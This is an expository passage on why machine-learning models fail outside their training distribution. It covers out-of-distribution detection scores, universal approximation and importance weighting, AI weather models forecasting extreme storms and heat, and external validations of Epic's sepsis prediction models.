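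Le Lan and Dinh's theorems assume that the data are continuous and that the true density is positive everywhere. If an anomaly's true density is zero, it remains zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would detect the anomaly. They reply that even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. That is true, but researchers usually train flows with uniform noise of at most one gray level, which does not make distant collections of images overlap. The argument also does not directly apply to models that assign probabilities to discrete pixel values, because their ranking depends on how one groups the possible values.

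Dividing the density by that of a second, background distribution avoids the dependence on coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the background is uniform in wind speed, the ratio is 2v whether the engineer records speed or power. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have used models of altered training images, general image compressors and models of a large mixed collection of images as backgrounds. These choices can cancel the advantage of smooth textures, but each is an assumption about what anomalies look like. An engineer who chose a background uniform in power would rank the winds in the opposite order.

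### What a detector can learn from normal data

In practice, a detector must learn from a finite sample of normal data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask when enough examples can make it as accurate as one likes. They prove that this may be impossible even if normal and unfamiliar data never overlap, an assumption Zhang and colleagues make about house numbers. The values between two training examples could be normal but not yet sampled, or they could all be unfamiliar, and a finite sample is consistent with both.

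Learning becomes possible if unfamiliar data always lie more than some known distance τ from all normal data. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the normal region. This rule needs no density model, so the reversal cannot affect it. Learning is also possible if the two kinds of data never overlap and the density of either cannot change too abruptly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because the usual test collections have such properties.

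Under the distance assumption, calculating the required number of examples in advance requires knowing a limit on how widely the normal data spread. Even then, the number can be impractically large. If the normal data fill the interval from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, five well-placed examples are enough. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 requires at least four billion. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the rule is more practical with a short list of features that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

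## Experiments with classifiers used to detect unfamiliar data

An image classifier learns to turn pixels into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called *features*. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a *logit*. Researchers have built many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors from features and logits because anyone who runs a classifier already has them.

### Confidence and distance

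The *softmax* function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a classifier's highest class probability as a score and flagged inputs for which it was low. They treated detecting misclassified inputs and detecting inputs from another distribution as separate tasks. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, the AUC was 0.93 for misclassified images and 0.95 for photographs of unfamiliar scenes. The probabilities were misleading, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

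Other detectors measure distance between features. A common choice, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class,

d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is its average over the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. A difference from μ_c adds less to d(x) in directions where the features vary a lot within classes. The detector flags inputs with a large d(x).

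Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using a single feature, which is normally distributed with mean −1 for cats and mean 1 for dogs, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If cats and dogs are equally common, the correct probability of "dog" at feature value h is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), which a softmax layer can represent exactly.

| Feature value | Highest class probability | Squared distance to nearest class |
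|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 16 |

The classifier's confidence is lowest at a feature value of 0, even though that is the most common value among cats and dogs. Its confidence is almost total at 5, which is about 3,600 times rarer. A detector based on distance correctly ranks 5 as more unusual than 0, but neither it nor a detector based on confidence flags a fox with a feature value of 1.

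A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" is well-specified for cats and dogs but misspecified once foxes appear, because it must give at least half the probability to one of two wrong labels. A detector that flags low confidence catches a fox only if the fox looks like something between a cat and a dog. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, make a similar point about detectors that flag high entropy in the class probabilities. Such a detector in effect compares familiar data with a version of the same data in which ambiguous inputs are more common.

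### What the two scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no small adjustment will make these scores reliable. Confidence measures how clearly one known label beats the others, and distance measures how unusual the features are, but neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues call this use of classifiers "misspecified", a broader use of the word than for a model family that does not contain the data-generating process. The cat-and-dog model, for example, is exactly right about cats and dogs but still cannot detect foxes.

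In one test of distance-based detection, a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of new images correctly. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The features it produced for images of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

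The team then looked for the sources of the detection error in four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. They count the oracle's remaining error as irreducible. Next, they computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for each unfamiliar collection. This raised the AUC by more than 0.10 on average. But for one network, the 32 directions chosen to detect one collection worsened detection of two others. An engineer therefore cannot choose the right directions without knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

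Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" overstates it, because the oracle is linear and uses only the final features. A nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. *Catalyst* (2026) reports consistently better detection using statistics from an earlier stage, before the network averages its features over the image, so some of the information missing from the final features is still in the network.

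Classifiers could be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. Confidence separated these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of unfamiliar classes, with an AUC of only about 0.6. The networks also labeled pictures of striped textures, an unfamiliar category, about as confidently as familiar photographs.

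Li and colleagues also set the confidence threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images, it accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with the 95% that a detector guessing at random would accept.

A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed the same weakness. At the same threshold, four uncertainty scores accepted 95% to 96% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, and 83% to 88% of examples from a third, QNLI. The SNLI result is no better than guessing. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples does no harm when the model labels them correctly.

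### Larger models, ensembles and example outliers

Larger networks with more varied training data did better. At the 95% threshold, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet accepted 77% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. Even for this network, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle. Detection improved abruptly for networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the images in ImageNet-OOD, so the "unfamiliar" classes were not new to them.

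Ensembles and Bayesian networks aim to detect unfamiliar inputs through epistemic uncertainty. For class probabilities p, the usual split into noise and epistemic uncertainty becomes

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I,

where H is the entropy, E averages over the plausible parameter values, and I measures how much the individual predictions disagree. Li and colleagues argue that I vanishes as training data accumulate, although foxes remain as unfamiliar as before. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer for three classes on top of fixed features. With more training data it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did hardly better than a single model.

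This argument requires that the training data determine every parameter that matters for the unfamiliar inputs. That may hold for a linear last layer, but a whole network can behave like the family x² + c × max(0, x − 1), whose members differ above x = 1 no matter how much training data comes from [0, 1]. An ensemble can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs even with unlimited training data, but it will miss those on which its members agree.

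*Outlier exposure* adds example outliers to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them. The loss becomes

average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers,

where the target for every outlier is an equal probability for each class. Li and colleagues tried this with a network for CIFAR-10. It improved the detection of most collections of unfamiliar classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as added noise or photographs from another source. A network trained to be unsure about unusual images can become less accurate on unusual images of familiar things. The exact loss may be different for other networks and outliers, since this experiment used one small network and one set of outliers. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026)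 cites work in which the advantage of outlier exposure fades as the benchmark grows.

A more direct remedy for the missing label is to add one for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but failed for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Adding the label allows the network to give the right answer, but it still has to learn from examples which inputs belong in the extra class.

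### Unfamiliar or mistaken

The operator of a classifier usually wants to know when the classifier is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore propose judging monitors by whether they reject inputs the classifier gets wrong, familiar or not. They call this task *out-of-model-scope* detection.

The following numbers are illustrative. Of 1,000 photographs of known objects, 200 show the objects in fog, which was absent from the training data.

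| Inputs | Classified correctly | Misclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unfamiliar | 140 | 60 | 200 |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 200 unfamiliar photographs and no others. Rejecting them removes 60 of the 100 errors, along with 140 correct answers, and leaves 800 answers with an error rate of 5%, down from 10%. The 40 remaining errors include any that arise because the model family is too small even for the familiar data.

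If the 200 unfamiliar photographs showed new classes instead, the classifier would get all of them wrong, and the perfect detector would catch 200 of the 240 errors without rejecting a correct answer. The result also depends on how common new classes are. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs showed new classes and the classifier still erred on 5% of the others, the detector would catch 10 errors and miss about 50.

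Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection catches a network's errors in 54 scenarios, which paired 27 unfamiliar data sets with two types of network. Some data sets contained new classes, some contained familiar images with changes such as blur, and some contained *adversarial attacks*, tiny changes designed to make a network fail. The team simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image. For new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. For the other two kinds, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

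They then compared six real monitors on all 54 scenarios and found different rankings under the two criteria. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the range seen in training, was clearly the best at catching errors but not at catching unfamiliar inputs. Fitting it only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its alarms that were right. A few misclassified training images had widened the range it treated as normal.

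A perfect error monitor is even harder to achieve than a perfect OOD detector. With two classes, it would give a perfect classifier, because one could switch every answer it flagged. No monitor can be perfect when some errors come from noise. But Guérin and colleagues propose a way to score monitors, and anyone with labeled test data can count the errors a monitor catches.

### Five kinds of shift

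In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2024) tested 17 existing scores on BROAD, a benchmark that uses ImageNet as the familiar data. It includes five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks, corruptions such as blur or snow, computer-generated images, and photographs that show objects from two or more known classes. The table gives the AUC of three of these scores, and of a combination, for a *vision transformer*, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

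| Score | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Distance, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Distance, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Combination of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Distance measured over all layers was the best of the three for attacks and corruptions, but it was much worse than guessing for photographs with several classes. Results also depended on the network. Among the existing scores, distance in the last layer had the best average for the vision transformer but the third-worst for a ResNet-50.

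Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the combined detector by fitting a mixture of ten normal distributions to the eight scores of correctly classified familiar images. The detector flags an input whose scores are improbable together, even if each is ordinary by itself. It rarely beat the best single score for a given shift, but it had no weak spot comparable to those of the individual scores.

They also tested error detection and reached a different conclusion from Guérin and colleagues. For attacks and corruptions, they found the relative performance of the methods "remarkably consistent" whether the aim was to detect shifted images or only the misclassified ones. One reason is that they used corruptions at full strength. The ResNet-50 classified only 6% to 56% of the corrupted images correctly, depending on the corruption, so most shifted images were also errors.

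Their figures show an exception when the task is to detect misclassified corrupted images rather than all corrupted images. Softmax confidence ranks fourth of the 17 scores with the vision transformer and fifth with the ResNet-50 on this task, but 15th and 14th for detecting corrupted images. This makes sense, because a classifier can confidently and correctly identify a dog in a slightly blurred image. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, confidence detects the vision transformer's errors with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for distance in the last layer, although distance is better at detecting new classes.

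### When new classes are the main danger

OOD detection is easiest to justify where objects from new classes are likely and a wrong label has serious consequences. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that better generalization cannot help with such objects, because none of the known labels is right. A warning is then the most useful output, and a detector added to a trained classifier can provide one without reducing the classifier's accuracy. The AUC of 0.97 for new classes in BROAD shows that simple scores can detect them well.

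Warnings are less useful when new classes are rare, because a larger share of them are false. At the average rates that Li and colleagues found, a confidence detector flags 33.5% of images from new classes and 5% of images from familiar ones. If half of all images come from new classes, 87% of its warnings are correct, but if 1% do, only about 6% of its warnings are correct.

Some apparent failures of detectors come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network had been trained on office memos, the class used as unfamiliar data in the test. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUC to 0.911.

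Balachandran presents this as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, because correcting the test removes the fault. His corrected experiments also support their argument. In 19 settings without the fault, a linear classifier given labeled examples of the unfamiliar class separated it from the familiar data with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched this performance. The relevant information was present, but the detectors could not isolate it.

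*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a harder test, with unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, every ordinary classifier and detector in the study accepted most of the unfamiliar ones, even with stronger networks and better scores. The study also tested models that match images to text, which let the user list words for things outside the familiar classes. Using such a list beat the best logit-based detector for six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points. The study suggests that the size of the list and the choice of words are crucial, so these detectors also depend on what the user expects the unfamiliar images to show.

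## Experiments on whether more flexible models remove the error

A straight line cannot fit a parabola because the family of linear functions is too small. Neural networks with billions of parameters have far larger families, so some people argue that misspecification hardly matters for them. The strongest version of this argument is that a large network can approximate almost any relationship, so its family contains a member very close to the truth. Training would then behave as it does for a well-specified model, and more data would remove the remaining error, even under covariate shift.

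### What universal approximation guarantees

The first step of this argument relies on the *universal approximation theorem*, an early version of which George Cybenko proved in 1989. According to the theorem, a network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to within any positive tolerance across the whole range, provided it has enough units.

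For example, a network built from terms like max(0, x − c) can approximate the curve y = x² by joining points on it with straight pieces. With ten equal pieces on [0, 1], the error is at most 0.0025, and with a hundred it is at most 0.000025. The theorem leaves open how many units a harder function needs. For a function with ten inputs, dividing the range of each into ten gives ten billion cells to fit. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. And it applies only to the given inputs and outputs, so a larger network cannot supply a missing label for foxes or unrecorded spending on posters.

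The guarantee also holds only within the chosen range. If all of a network's bends lie in [0, 1], its output beyond 1 is a straight line. With many pieces, the slope of that line is close to 2, so the network predicts about 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. The table gives the average squared error on [1, 2] after training on unlimited data without noise.

| Family | Trained on [0, 1] | Trained on [0, 2] |
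|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1.34 | 0.089 |
| Networks with many pieces | 0.20 | close to 0 |

Using a larger model family or broader data reduces the error, but removing it requires both. The network's error of 0.20 comes from ignorance, because data from [0, 1] cannot determine which members of the family also fit the curve on [1, 2]. Over the whole number line, however, every finite network of this kind is misspecified, because its output eventually becomes a straight line in each direction while the parabola keeps curving.

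### Weights that stop mattering

A misspecified model has to make some errors, and weighting the training data changes where it makes them. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether this weighting still matters for networks that can classify every training example correctly. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many new images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weightings. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

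A classifier with two training examples, a cat at x = −1 and a dog at x = 1, shows why. Let its logit for "dog" be a(x − b), so that b is the boundary between the classes and a is the steepness. If the cat has weight w, the boundary with the lowest loss is approximately

b = ln(w) / (2a).

With w = 256, the boundary is at 0.28 when a = 10 and at 0.03 when a = 100. Both examples are already on the correct side, so training can keep lowering the loss by increasing a, which moves the boundary back toward the midpoint.

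L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, limits this growth. In the experiments it restored part of the weighting effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. An engineer correcting for a shift would therefore also have to tune the penalty, with no obvious rule for doing so.

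Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained the finding formally by how gradient descent selects among solutions, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the effect of importance weighting again faded. Both the original experiments and the replication weighted whole classes rather than individual inputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about covariate shift.

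Flexibility removed the visible misfit in these experiments, but the cat-and-dog networks still misclassified 15% to 20% of new images, and the training error no longer indicated this. A perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model is well-specified. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in one experiment, the training images remained separable, although no classifier could predict such random flips in new data.

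### Equal test scores, different failures

When many models in a family fit the data, training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. This is nearly the opposite of misspecification, where no model in the family fits well.

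Researchers trained the same network several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They compared the resulting networks on stress tests, such as separate groups of patients, images with added noise, or pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. Networks with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on these tests in every application tested, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

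D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from what they call structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor for the training data is wrong for its purpose. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctor's judgment, which might include information missing from the rest of the image, so every highly accurate predictor would use it. Retraining with another seed or using a larger network would reproduce the fault.

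Variation between training runs is good evidence of epistemic uncertainty, but runs that share a design can also share an error, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct.

A Bayesian neural network averages over the members that fit, instead of relying on one. Yet *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), by Izmailov and colleagues, found that such a network can do worse under covariate shift than a single fitted network. A small example shows how averaging can do harm. Suppose an outcome equals a positive input x, and the model also receives 100 other inputs that were always zero in training, like the corner pixels of handwritten digits. The model is

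max(0, vx + w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀₀z₁₀₀).

The data determine v = 1 but contain no information about the other weights, so each keeps its prior, for example a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all 100 extra inputs become 1 when the model is used, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 10. At x = 1, the average prediction is then about 4.5, because the function replaces negative values with zero. Training a single network with a small penalty on large weights sets the unused weights to zero, so the network correctly predicts 1.

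This failure also comes from ignorance, since the model family contains the true function. The single network does better only because zero is the right value for the unused weights. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 would also assume that these weights are close to zero, and the Bayesian average would then also be 1.00. Such assumptions matter more in a more flexible model because they determine more of its parameters.

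### Weather models trained without strong cyclones

Weather forecasting makes it easier to separate the effect of the model family from that of the training data. AI weather models are neural networks that predict the next state of the atmosphere. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one such network, FourCastNet, on several versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. They tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm.

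| Training data | Forecasts of the Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% removed, but no Category 3–5 cyclones | About the same |
| All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed (roughly Category 3–5) | Pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Such samples removed for one ocean basin only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

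When the model trained without strong storms started from a cyclone already beyond the 988 hPa limit, it forecast that the cyclone would weaken. The third version had as many training samples as the second, so the amount of data does not explain its failure. It was also about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

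All versions used the same network design, and the ones trained on data with strong storms forecast Category 5 cyclones reasonably well. The design can therefore forecast such storms, and the failure comes from the data. The team trained each version five times from different starting weights, and all five runs without strong storms failed in the same direction. This would have looked like a structural fault to anyone who tested only by varying the starting weights.

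The ocean-basin exception shows that training examples do not have to come from the same place as the test storms. Without strong Western Pacific storms in training, the network forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the version trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics, some with equally low pressure, did not help. They get their energy from a different process than tropical storms do, and their winds and pressures are related differently.

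In a real cyclone, the pull towards the low-pressure center nearly balances the forces from the wind's rotation. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms. More examples of the same kind evidently do not fix this error quickly, which makes misspecification or imperfect training a more likely cause. Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to fail to extrapolate too, but they retrained only FourCastNet because each run took about a week on four processors.

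### Unprecedented in Dubai, familiar elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought the Dubai area about 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometers wide. The maximum there in the models' training data was 33 millimeters. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. The models may not have been extrapolating, because their training data contained similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

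To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, the team trained it further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 millimeters of rain. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 millimeters, but it still forecast the winds and pressures well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model transfers what it learns between regions, which they call *translocation*, and find no evidence that it extrapolates from weaker storms.

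The first conclusion is well supported, since the altered data changed nothing around Dubai itself. The second needs more caution, because capping the rainfall both withholds examples of heavy rain and trains the network to predict too little rain from strong storms. A model capable of extrapolation might therefore also have failed.

Rare events can cause errors even when the training data include them. The five heaviest comparable storms between 2020 and 2023 each brought more than 90 millimeters of rain. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60, although the training data contained a comparable storm with 126. Sun and colleagues divide a network's error into approximation, generalization and optimization error, which correspond roughly to misspecification, ignorance and failures of training. They attribute part of the shortfall to *spectral bias*, the tendency of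 training to capture broad patterns better than fine detail, which smooths out sharp peaks. For example, a third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimeters for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, so its training data cannot have limited it to 33. Universal approximation does not remove this kind of error, because training can fail to find a good function even when the family contains one.

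### Records, averages and ensembles

Comparisons with physical models seemed at first to confirm that AI weather models cannot go beyond their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke the record since 1979 for their location and month. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, counted by location and time. On most ordinary weather, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi matched or beat HRES, the leading physical forecast from the European weather center ECMWF. On records, HRES was better at almost all lead times, and the AI models underestimated heat by an amount that grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the AI models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme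 values in their training data.

The shortfall can also grow linearly when nothing caps the forecasts. Suppose a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part with variance 4 and an unpredictable part with variance 1, both normally distributed. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the predictable part. On days that turn out 5 degrees too warm, this ideal forecast averages 4, and on days 10 degrees too warm it averages 8. The shortfall doubles from 1 degree to 2 only because we selected days on which the unpredictable part was large. The AI models in the comparison are designed to predict this kind of average outcome, while HRES is a single simulation that does not shrink towards the average.

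Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and also selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and HRES still did better. But they scored each model against its own reference data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored all the models against the same reference for 2020. On temperature records, the AI models had smaller errors when that reference was ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors when it was ECMWF's operational analysis. HRES was better on the strength of record winds with either reference.

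A fairer comparison uses *ensembles*, which give many possible forecasts and so a probability for each outcome. A model that outputs only an average is misspecified because it cannot represent the spread of possible weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI ensembles on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures lay above every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The gap was smaller at weather stations, with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble and 50% to 52% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction also lowered the physical ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, although the AI ensembles still had better probability scores overall.

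Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physical one, using a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physical one at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at a threshold two local standard deviations beyond it. Only 28 cases exceeded that higher threshold, and on these, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physical one. The AI ensembles scored better overall because they gave fewer false alarms. The physical ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. For extreme cold, with 203 cases beyond the corresponding threshold, all four AI ensembles did better on the records themselves. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI ensemble was worse throughout.

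These results refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast local records. As Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that the models extrapolate, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather in another. They also do not isolate the benefit of a larger family, because the ensembles differ from the earlier models in their training methods and often in their data, as well as in what they can represent.

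### Where cyclone forecasts have improved

AI models predict a cyclone's path much better than its strength. The path depends largely on winds over a wide area, which are not rare, while strength depends on rare conditions near the center. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI ensemble FGN predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds, at least for the first several days. Unusual paths can also be a problem. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather beat physical models on paths overall but not on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

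Broader training data may be a better remedy for errors in forecasts of cyclone strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Its inputs were much coarser than those of regional models, so it did not need fine resolution to reach this accuracy. But the average over three seasons does not establish how accurate it would be for a storm stronger than any in its database.

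### Language models

Zhang and colleagues list large language models among the systems observed to have the same difficulty outside the training distribution. The cause is harder to identify in these models because developers usually enlarge the network and its training text together. If the larger model does better on a task that seems new, either change may be responsible, as with the image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

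The cyclone experiment suggests a way to separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of having relevant training data. A developer could train two models of the same size, removing all text related to a certain task from one model's training data and an equal amount of random text from the other's, then repeat the comparison at a larger size. If the gap between the two models shrank as size increased, flexibility would be compensating for missing examples. If it did not, the larger model's success would depend on having relevant text in its training data. Finding all the relevant text would be difficult. In the cyclone experiment, a single pressure threshold was enough to identify the strong storms to remove, but a method of reasoning can appear in a textbook, a forum post and a computer program without any words in common.

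## Measurements and case reports from deployed systems

In the cyclone experiment, the researchers knew which storms they had left out of the training data, so they could trace the bad forecasts to that gap. The operator of a deployed system usually notices first that predictions are wrong more often than expected, without knowing what the training data lacked. Even counting the errors can be hard, because somebody has to collect the true outcomes and decide what counts as an error.

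### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of the condition. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

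*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 past hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model distinguished these hospitalizations from the others with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

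With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, about one in eight, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

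Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. A model can predict billing codes well but the onset of illness badly, so if misspecification depends on what people use a model to describe, the same regression could be adequate for one use and misspecified for the other.

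Results also vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible model family that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. For each health system, they found the cutoff score that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

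| Health system | Sepsis cases | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. If 6.4% of its patients had sepsis and the model still separated septic from non-septic patients as well as it does now, about half of the alerts there would be correct. A hospital manager who compared only the share of correct alerts would misjudge where the model works best.

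The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of evaluation when no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of the total.

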